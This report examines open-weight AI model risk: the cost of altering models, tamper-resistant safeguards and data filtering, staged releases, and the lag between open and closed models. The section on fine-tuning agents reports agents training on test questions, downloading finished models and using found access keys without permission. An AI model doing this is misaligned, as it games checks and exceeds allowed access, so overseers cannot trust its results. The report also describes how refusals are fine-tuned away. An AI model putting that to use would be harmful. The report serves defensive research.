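Merging models can be cheaper than fine-tuning them because it needs no further training or special chips, only enough storage for the files. If one person fine-tunes a base model for chemistry and another fine-tunes the same model for coding, a third can average the two sets of weights, number by number, and the result often has some of both skills. Merging rarely works on models that don't share a base model, because weights in the same position then have unrelated functions.

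Distillation is also easier for someone who holds the weights. A customer who distils a closed model usually sees little more than the text it produces. Someone who runs the model privately can read the probability it assigns to every possible next token, so each example carries more information, and they can generate as many examples as their hardware allows. A common goal is a small model that does one job nearly as well as the large one and runs on a much cheaper machine.

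Large developers now use distillation to combine models. Lambert describes a method that Xiaomi introduced with its MiMo-V2-Flash model and that DeepSeek and Nvidia have since adopted. The developer first trains a specialist model for each field, then trains a single "student" model on the student's own attempts, with the specialists as teachers.

Distillation has limits even for capable teams. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that it helps Chinese developers score well on established benchmarks but is "not a panacea", and that closed models have tended to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. A distilled model learns best what the examples from the original model cover, so it may do well on familiar tests but still fail at new tasks.

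### Agents that fine-tune models

Until recently, someone who wanted to fine-tune a model had to find suitable data, choose sensible settings and work out why the training program had crashed. AI agents can now do much of this. Rank and colleagues measured how well they do it by giving each agent a base model with between 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights and asking it to raise the model's score on a test. Each agent had one H100 GPU for ten hours and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The study used four base models and seven tests, covering mathematics, coding, science, health advice, creative writing and the use of software tools.

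In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 was assigned to train Google's Gemma 3 4B to write short Python functions. It found a public dataset, wrote a training program that used LoRA, and filtered out examples that overlapped with the test. Its first attempt, on 203,178 examples, was 38% complete when it ran out of time after almost six hours. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples and tried again, then tracked down a missing file that had stopped the trained model from loading. After a final round on 30,000 examples, Gemma's test score had risen from 0 to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude fees. Renting the chip for that long would cost $23 to $28.

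Across all the tasks, the agents' results were far below those of professional teams. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the developers' own finished versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Even that gain may overstate the agents' ability, because the base models reached 18.1% without any training when the prompt contained a few worked examples. Much of what the agents taught the models may have been how to answer in the right format.

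The agents did much better on some narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formatted command for another program. Google's own version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that Google was building a general-purpose model, with far more computing power, while the agent was training for a single test. A person who wants a model for a particular harmful purpose may also need only one skill. But the comparison is imperfect, because the agents had a ready-made test to measure their progress, and many harmful tasks have no such test.

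The agents also needed supervision. Some trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training their own, or used access keys they found to generate data without permission. Another model checked for forbidden shortcuts, and any run it caught received the untrained model's score. A user who lacks the skill to check an agent's work could easily end up with a model that only appears to have improved.

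Newer agents are better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results on the same seven tests for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. Sol's version scored higher than the official one on function calling (93.5% against 84%) but much lower on creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%). The March averages covered four base models, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable, but the gap between agents and professionals looks a good deal smaller.

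In the same results, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 30.3%, about level with Claude Opus 4.8 at 30.8%. In March the best open-weight agent, GLM-5, had averaged 13.9%, less than the base models scored with a few examples in the prompt. Anthropic or OpenAI can block a request for Claude or GPT to build a harmful model, but neither company sees the request if someone gives it to Kimi K3 running on rented chips.

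Researchers are also training models specifically to fine-tune other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce large numbers of fine-tuning tasks so that a model can learn the skill through practice. Earlier projects mostly gave existing models better tools and a more structured way of working.

Fine-tuning is only one part of AI research. Owen (2026) argues in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate the whole field, citing early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. This is somewhat reassuring about who can advance the frontier, but less so about misuse, because someone who wants to alter an open model can simply use a published method.

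### Who can do what

AI developers are often vague about the people they worry will misuse their models. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found undefined labels such as "well-resourced". The start-up Magic was a rare exception, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Zhang argues that developers of open-weight models in particular should describe such people precisely before releasing a model, because they can't reverse the release.

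Zhang proposes describing a possible attacker by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Technical skill has five levels. People at the first level can write prompts. Those at the second can run and quantise their own copy of a model, those at the third can build software around a model, and those at the fourth can change its weights. People at the fifth make discoveries that extend what anyone can do.

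Money also has five levels, with boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. Zhang places buying a group of chips for fine-tuning between $50,000 and $1 million, large-scale malicious fine-tuning between $1 million and $10 million, and pre-training a frontier model above $10 million. Most attackers have had much less. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost under $50,000.

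At the rents in the table above, $50,000 pays for 17,000 to 20,000 hours on an H100. That is more than enough for LoRA, but only about 2% of the roughly one million chip-hours Meta used, on older and slower chips, to train the largest LLaMA. A group with the budget of a typical terrorist plot could therefore alter an open model many times, but could not have trained even a leading model of early 2023 at the time.

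Time can be a tighter limit than money. One of Zhang's sample profiles is a five-person criminal group with $50,000 to $1 million that wants results within a week. The group could fine-tune a model with LoRA in that time, but could not build and check thousands of environments as Z.ai did.

The skill levels are harder to apply now that agents can do some of the work. Zhang puts fine-tuning and pre-training on the same level because both change the weights directly. But the $30 fine-tuning job that Claude Opus 4.5 completed has little in common with pre-training a frontier model, and the person who ordered it would need to know little more than how to write a prompt and rent a chip. Money and skill are no longer much of an obstacle to simple changes. An attacker's knowledge of the field in which they want to do harm may matter more, since they still have to choose the right examples and recognise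 a wrong answer.

States, unlike everyone else, can pay for the whole process. According to Interconnects, training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying one on a large scale. A government with chips and engineers could afford to train its own, so open weights would mainly save it time.

The table applies these costs to four broad kinds of actor. Each cell estimates what open weights change, compared with a world where developers kept all their models on their own servers.

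| Actor | Training a new model | Altering an existing model | Using a model as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, with up to a few thousand dollars | Almost nothing. Pre-training a strong model stays out of reach. | A great deal. LoRA works on a gaming card, and an agent can do simple jobs. | Private use of mid-sized models at home and of the largest by the hour, with no account to suspend. |
| Skilled small team, with up to about $1 million | A little. Open models can supply training examples for small specialist models. | The most. The team can fine-tune very large models and combine several specialists. | Constant private use of a model such as GLM-5.2, built into the team's own tools. |
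| Funded company, with tens of millions or more | Some savings, from using open models as teachers and copying published methods. | It can skip pre-training and attempt broad improvements like those in GLM-5.3. | Lower costs and more privacy, though it could usually have bought access to a closed model. |
| State | Little for a state with its own AI industry. Others gain a teacher and a model to study. | A quick start on secret modifications, which it could otherwise make only to a model it had trained or stolen. | Secrecy, and no risk that a foreign company cuts off access. |

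## Which safeguards survive release

Because altering an open-weight model costs so little, a developer worried about misuse has to ask which safeguards will still work on a copy that someone else controls. Some safeguards are software and company rules around the model, and others are in the weights.

### Around the model and inside the weights

A company that runs a closed model can check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. It can also look for misuse across many conversations, verify who its customers are, ban accounts, and withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI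 went back to the old one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

None of these measures is part of the weights. Someone who runs a downloaded copy doesn't run the filter, and the developer never sees the requests. Developers can publish a filter along with the model, which may prevent accidental misuse and give businesses a starting point for their own filters, but anyone running the model can switch it off. A developer can also filter requests to its own hosted version of an open model, but a customer it bans can download the weights instead.

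Safety tests may use a less restricted version of a closed model than the public gets. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes government tests in which US closed models ran without the external safeguards that their public versions have. In the same tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Unlike the closed models, Kimi K3 is available for anyone to download and run without restrictions.

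Every copy of a model's weights includes the safeguards built into them. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or try to ensure it lacks the knowledge to fulfil them. Developers usually choose refusals, but people can train these away cheaply, as Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Once one person shares an altered copy, others can download it, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of such text models are already in circulation.

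Qi and colleagues distinguish two standards for a built-in safeguard. The first is whether ordinary users will remove it by accident, as a business might when fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose. The second is whether it will stop an attacker who is trying to remove it. Refusals have some value by the first standard, but only the second matters for harms where a single successful attack would be a disaster.

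### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned a dangerous subject. Earlier research had suggested that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes and leaves a model's existing knowledge in place, so further fine-tuning can bring hidden knowledge back. If the model never had the knowledge, an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning.

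The experiment used "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filter for the training data had two stages. The first searched each document for key terms, which a language model had taken from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed, and these made up about 92% of the pre-training documents. In the second stage, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled examples could identify which of the remaining documents were really about the unwanted subjects. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

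O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had caught, which was 8.4% of the pre-training documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final phase. The "weak" filter was the same during pre-training but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed about 5% of documents.

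On the standard multiple-choice test of what the models knew, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with an expected 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones about 34%. In a harder version, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

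The filter did little measurable damage to general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the model with the weak filter scored 44.7%, against 45.7% for the unfiltered one, but it did slightly better on three tests of common sense and reading. Both were weak models, trained only until they could pass half of the original biology test. A stronger model might lose abilities these models never had, especially since the word list also removed many harmless documents.

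#### How well the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues tested tamper resistance by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects. This took 10,000 steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout and withstood more than ten times as much training as the best safeguards that developers add after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back.

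Ten thousand steps is still a small amount of training. The attack used about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. That would cost around $100 at the rents given in the previous section, which are for a slightly older chip. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The test questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to create, and they suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. That would use up much of the budget of most terrorist plots in the study Zhang cites. But nobody has measured how good the text has to be, so this estimate is rather speculative.

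#### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Someone could therefore recover much of what the filter removed by connecting a filtered model to a search engine or a folder of papers.

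A model's ability to use harmful text supplied by an attacker matters less when the information is easy to find, because a person with a search engine could have read it without the model. It matters more if the difficult part is understanding the papers. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that scrambles how a model processes harmful material, gave some protection, and models trained this way resisted answering even when the text was supplied. It worked well with filtering, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

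#### What a filter can remove

Filtering training data seems to work for detailed technical knowledge but not for general behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models of this kind and found them only slightly more resistant to hostile fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Filtering probably works better for precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of the documents, whereas a model needs no specific knowledge to be abusive or to try to help with a crime.

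Teaching false facts did not help either. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the biology documents with errors in them and added these versions to the training data. They often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests, perhaps because the models became more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

It is also unclear how well filtering works in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off than removing whole documents, and that filtering became more effective as models grew. But it did not establish this trend beyond about 7 billion weights, and GLM-5.2 has more than 100 times as many. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Casper and colleagues also mention that filtering was ineffective when OpenAI tried it on gpt-oss,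 and that developers publish too little about their filters to explain why the results differ.

Even so, filtering has better evidence behind it than any other safeguard for open weights. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a set of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls it "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

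### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before pre-training, so it is no use to a developer who already has a finished model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method for that case, called TAR. It first suppresses the dangerous knowledge, then repeatedly simulates an attack on the model and adjusts the weights so that the attack would fail. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimise

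a × R(attack(θ)) + b × K(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated round of hostile fine-tuning. R is low if the attacked model's predictions about the dangerous subject are still uncertain, and K is low if the original model has kept its ordinary abilities. a and b set the balance between these aims, and for biology Tamirisa and colleagues used a = 4 and b = 1.

The choice of R made a large difference. Rewarding the model for making the attacker's training go badly taught it to disrupt only the first few steps, after which the attack succeeded. Rewarding it for staying uncertain eventually blocked the simulated attack from beginning to end.

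Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and tested it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. Without any defence, the model scored 70.5% on the biology questions. TAR reduced this to 28.1%, and the average after the attacks was 35.2%, compared with 61.3% for the best of the other defences. The results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar, but general knowledge scores fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a model that has to compete with others. TAR also did little to preserve refusals. After hostile fine-tuning, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

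Qi and colleagues then repeated some of the tests on the published models. Tamirisa and colleagues had at one point claimed resistance to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the set-up could make the defence much less effective, and that some attacks succeeded when run again. They recommend narrower claims, like a safe's rating, which certifies that the safe will withstand a skilled burglar with common tools for a stated number of minutes.

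The table compares the three kinds of built-in safeguard.

| Safeguard | Hostile fine-tuning it withstood | Cost to general ability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | A few steps | Small | The knowledge is still there |
| TAR | Usually 500 steps, but less in some repeat tests | 10.6 points on average | Fails when the attack differs from those in training |
| Filtered pre-training data | Up to 10,000 steps | Almost none in small models | The user can supply the missing information |

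The step counts are only a rough guide because the tests used different models, data and batch sizes. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences.

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a good defence of this kind only makes an attack harder, and that AI models will increasingly do the engineering needed for one. The fine-tuning agents described in the previous section support this. Filtering one developer's model also achieves little if attackers can use an equally capable unfiltered one, and older unfiltered models will stay available whatever developers do next.

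### What developers did in 2026

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company first removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for Kimi K3.

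The removal roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The score still rose 48 points over Kimi K3, but it would have risen 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the rest probably came from the model getting better at programming in general. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem for filtering, since finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to attack.

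The change may also be less durable than the gaps in knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Moonshot could leave hacking practice out of the post-training, but the model kept whatever its base had learned about hacking during pre-training. Anyone restoring the missing skill would be adding to a model that already had most of it. Moonshot deserves some credit for measuring the effect and publishing the numbers, which Maier calls unusual for a model launch.

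#### GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs if their maintainers asked.

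This form of staged release gives defenders a head start, but it doesn't make the final model less capable, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over what people did with the weights. The benefit depends on how much defenders get done before the weights are released. Two weeks is long enough for defenders with a good model to find many software flaws, but it is a short time for maintainers to write and test fixes and for everyone who uses the software to install them.

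#### Inkling

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company tested for dangerous knowledge, the ability to use it, and general misuse. It also tried harmful prompts in 17 languages, and some prompts included images or audio. Four outside organisations with early access to Inkling ran their own tests: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become.

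Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This judgement about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do, was fairly easy to make because Inkling was not at the frontier. But if each developer compares its model with the latest open release and accepts a small increase in risk, the total increase may become large without anyone having approved it.

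For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes going beyond two weeks of partner access and widening access in stages. A developer could begin with a monitored API, then offer fine-tuning on its own machines and access for vetted defenders, and publish the weights only if the evidence from each stage supports the next. A model that is too dangerous to release today might become safe enough to release once defences improve. The developer also has to move through the stages quickly, because what defenders learn from an old model may not help them against a new one.

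### Testing for the worst case

The developer of a closed model can test the system customers will use, with its refusals and filters in place. Users can change open weights after release, so the developer can't test every version that will be used. A model that refuses a dangerous request in testing may still be able to fulfil it, and an attacker can fine-tune it to stop refusing. The developer therefore has to fine-tune the model as an attacker would, and decide whether to release it based on what the altered version can do.

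*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software for measuring the difference in a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards. This gap tends to grow with model size, presumably because refusals hide more ability in a larger model. A good result on an ordinary safety test therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve. In July 2025 the paper found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing for this gap. OpenAI published such tests of gpt-oss the next month in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), and Thinking Machines' study of Inkling is a more recent example.

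Testing of this kind can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks that a failed attempt sets only a lower limit on what a better one might achieve. The developer has to stop testing before release, while attackers can keep trying for years with better data and newer tools.

### What developers still need to solve

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems, which they sort into five areas:

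- **Training data:** which harmful abilities filtering can prevent, how to filter in many languages and at very large scale, and whether a dangerous ability can emerge from harmless documents.
- **Tamper-resistant training:** how to make removing a safeguard as difficult as possible.
- **Tampering tests:** how to measure what an attacker could get out of the weights.
- **Staged release:** how to learn from limited access before making a decision that nobody can reverse.
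- **Tracing:** how to work out which model an altered copy came from, and where people are using it.

They don't expect a complete solution. With enough fine-tuning on enough data, they write, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this take as much fine-tuning and data as possible. They also want developers to publish more about their methods and test results, because outsiders can't tell from the weights alone what a developer filtered out or how well the filtering worked.

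Some researchers are working on more radical designs. One would encrypt the weights so that a model runs only after someone authorises it. Another would keep certain skills in separate modules that the developer leaves out of the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls encryption promising, but nobody has demonstrated either approach on a frontier model.

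### A framework for deciding on release

Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026 by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, turns many of these ideas into recommendations. It covers only open-weight models near the frontier. Its main principle is that a developer should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. External safeguards can reduce the risk from a closed model, while a public release reaches ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-funded groups all at once. A professional team can remove an open model's safeguards and pass the modified model on to people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

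Under the framework, developers should weigh where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release is unacceptable when the first three together outweigh the fourth. The developer then places the model in one of three zones. A model is "green" if even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk, and the developer can publish its weights. A "yellow" model needs stronger safeguards and a restricted or staged release, and a "red" one should stay unreleased until the developer has reduced the risk.

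Developers should also filter hazardous material out of the training data and give outside auditors full access to the weights. They should repeat the relevant tests whenever they significantly change a model's training, the tools it can use or how it is released. The most intensive checks are for open models that would outperform the best closed ones.

These recommendations are sensible, but the framework leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. It offers no formula for comparing an attacker's abilities with society's defences, and it accepts that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Its example of good practice is the staged release of GLM-5.3 by Z.ai, a company represented among its authors.

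The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Limited access works only until the developer publishes the weights, and after that the only protections left are those built into them. Before fully releasing a yellow model, a developer would need a good reason to think the risk had fallen, for example because maintainers had fixed the flaws the model could exploit. A two-week wait alone should not change the model's classification.

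## How far open models trail closed ones

How much harm an open release can add depends partly on how close the model is to the frontier. People usually express this as a lag in months. For an open-weight model with a given score on some test:

lag = release date of the open model − date when a closed model first reached that score

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far the open model GLM-5.2 trails closed ones in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a long simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, 131 days after Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) and 204 days after Opus 4.5 (24 November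 2025), which is a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The longer figure is less certain. AISI has far fewer long tests than short ones, and a model may stall in a long attack either because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it has lost track of its plan.

### Months and index points

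Because results vary so much from test to test, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch can use the index to measure the gap between open and closed models in months or in points.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, or 7 points, since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap had varied a lot, and for seven weeks in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. This is weak evidence that the lag had grown, because the two analyses averaged it differently and the earlier interval includes four months.

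The 8 points are harder to square with the four months. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate 8 points would take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up with a closed one. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Epoch counts the open model as caught up if that model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if its ECI score is somewhat lower. The gap in points doesn't include this allowance. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six.

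Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how the rule works. It scored 151.6 in Epoch's May data. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But if the 1.9-point difference is noise, Kimi K2.6 was level with Gemini 3 Pro, which led until GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, and the lag is at most 4.3 months.

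The remaining month probably reflects how fast the frontier has moved recently. In Epoch's September data, the frontier score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that pace, about 16.5 points a year, the frontier gains 8 points in just under six months. Four months is therefore a generous figure for open models, and six is closer to what people usually mean by "behind".

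### Looking back and looking forward

The newest estimate, dated 3 December 2026, comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). It uses the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is always shortest on the day an open model is released, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one.

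All these figures measure how long open models took to match earlier closed models, not how long they will take to match today's best one. On 3 December the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was only 14 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro but 84 days further behind, so open developers could take much longer than 93 days to make up the 31 points.

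The two directions can give very different lags for the same model. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind GPT-4o when it came out in July 2024. In Epoch's September data, it was the first open model to outscore the original GPT-4, which was then 16 months old. The best closed score had risen by less than 4 points over those 16 months, so a model that barely beat GPT-4 was still close to the best closed model. A short lag can mean either that open developers have sped up or that closed developers have stalled.

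### The estimates side by side

Other groups have applied the same idea to different tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluator, combined results in hacking, software, science and mathematics to estimate each model's odds of solving a task. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then identifies the closed model with the result closest to GLM-5.2's. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and uses a separate set of tests for each. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a visual test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

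Open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) for the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. Closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and the length they can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is log₂(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months. Lyptus Research compared the length of hacking tasks and found a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

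| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | ECI, daily average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short and long hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking, and on all tests together | 4 and 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Time for an open model to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on agent tasks | 4.8 and 6 months |
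| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on the hacking version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

The hacking figures show no clear trend. AISI's range narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but Barry's later estimate is back at the top of it.

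### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in estimates of the lag comes from the choice of benchmark. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which put it only 3.4 months behind. On the ECI it scored 152.0, which Gemini 3 Pro had passed almost seven months earlier. Estimates for DeepSeek vary more. yaroslavvb puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while AISI found a lag of five months on its short tasks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in April 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind.

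Developers choose which benchmarks they publish, which makes their own comparisons especially unreliable. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks in the results Moonshot published. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), however, Kimi K3 was almost 4 points behind.

#### Tuning to public tests

A model's score on a public test rises by more than its general ability if the developer trains it on tasks that closely resemble the test, or fails to remove the test's questions from the training data. Private tests are harder to prepare for, and GLM-5.2 did much worse on one of them, CAISI's PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The table compares PortBench with two public tests.

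| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

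Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because a test on which every model scores above 90%, such as GPQA Diamond, leaves little room for a gap to show. But the same pattern appears in a larger comparison of 17 benchmarks from spring 2026, where open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public ones. Some of the private benchmarks were not completely private, so the true difference could be larger.

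Everyday work resembles public tests even less. Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

#### Effort spent on the open model

Tests can also underestimate an open model, because its score depends on the instructions, settings and tools it is given. AISI did not try to optimise these for the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

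Faulty hosting could also account for part of open models' larger lag on private tests. People with private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions from the developer, and those companies sometimes run open models with subtle faults. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

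For misuse risk, an open model's best performance matters more than its typical performance, because attackers can keep working on the model after testers have stopped.

#### Closed models that nobody outside has seen

Every estimate here counts from a closed model's release or announcement, but its developer has had the model for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026. Raschka puts Amazon's Ergo 175 days behind Fable 5, which would become about 290 days if counted from the end of training.

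This time counts when comparing how good each company is at building models. When judging how much an open release adds to the danger from outsiders, it is usually better to count from the closed model's release date, because few outsiders could use that model earlier.

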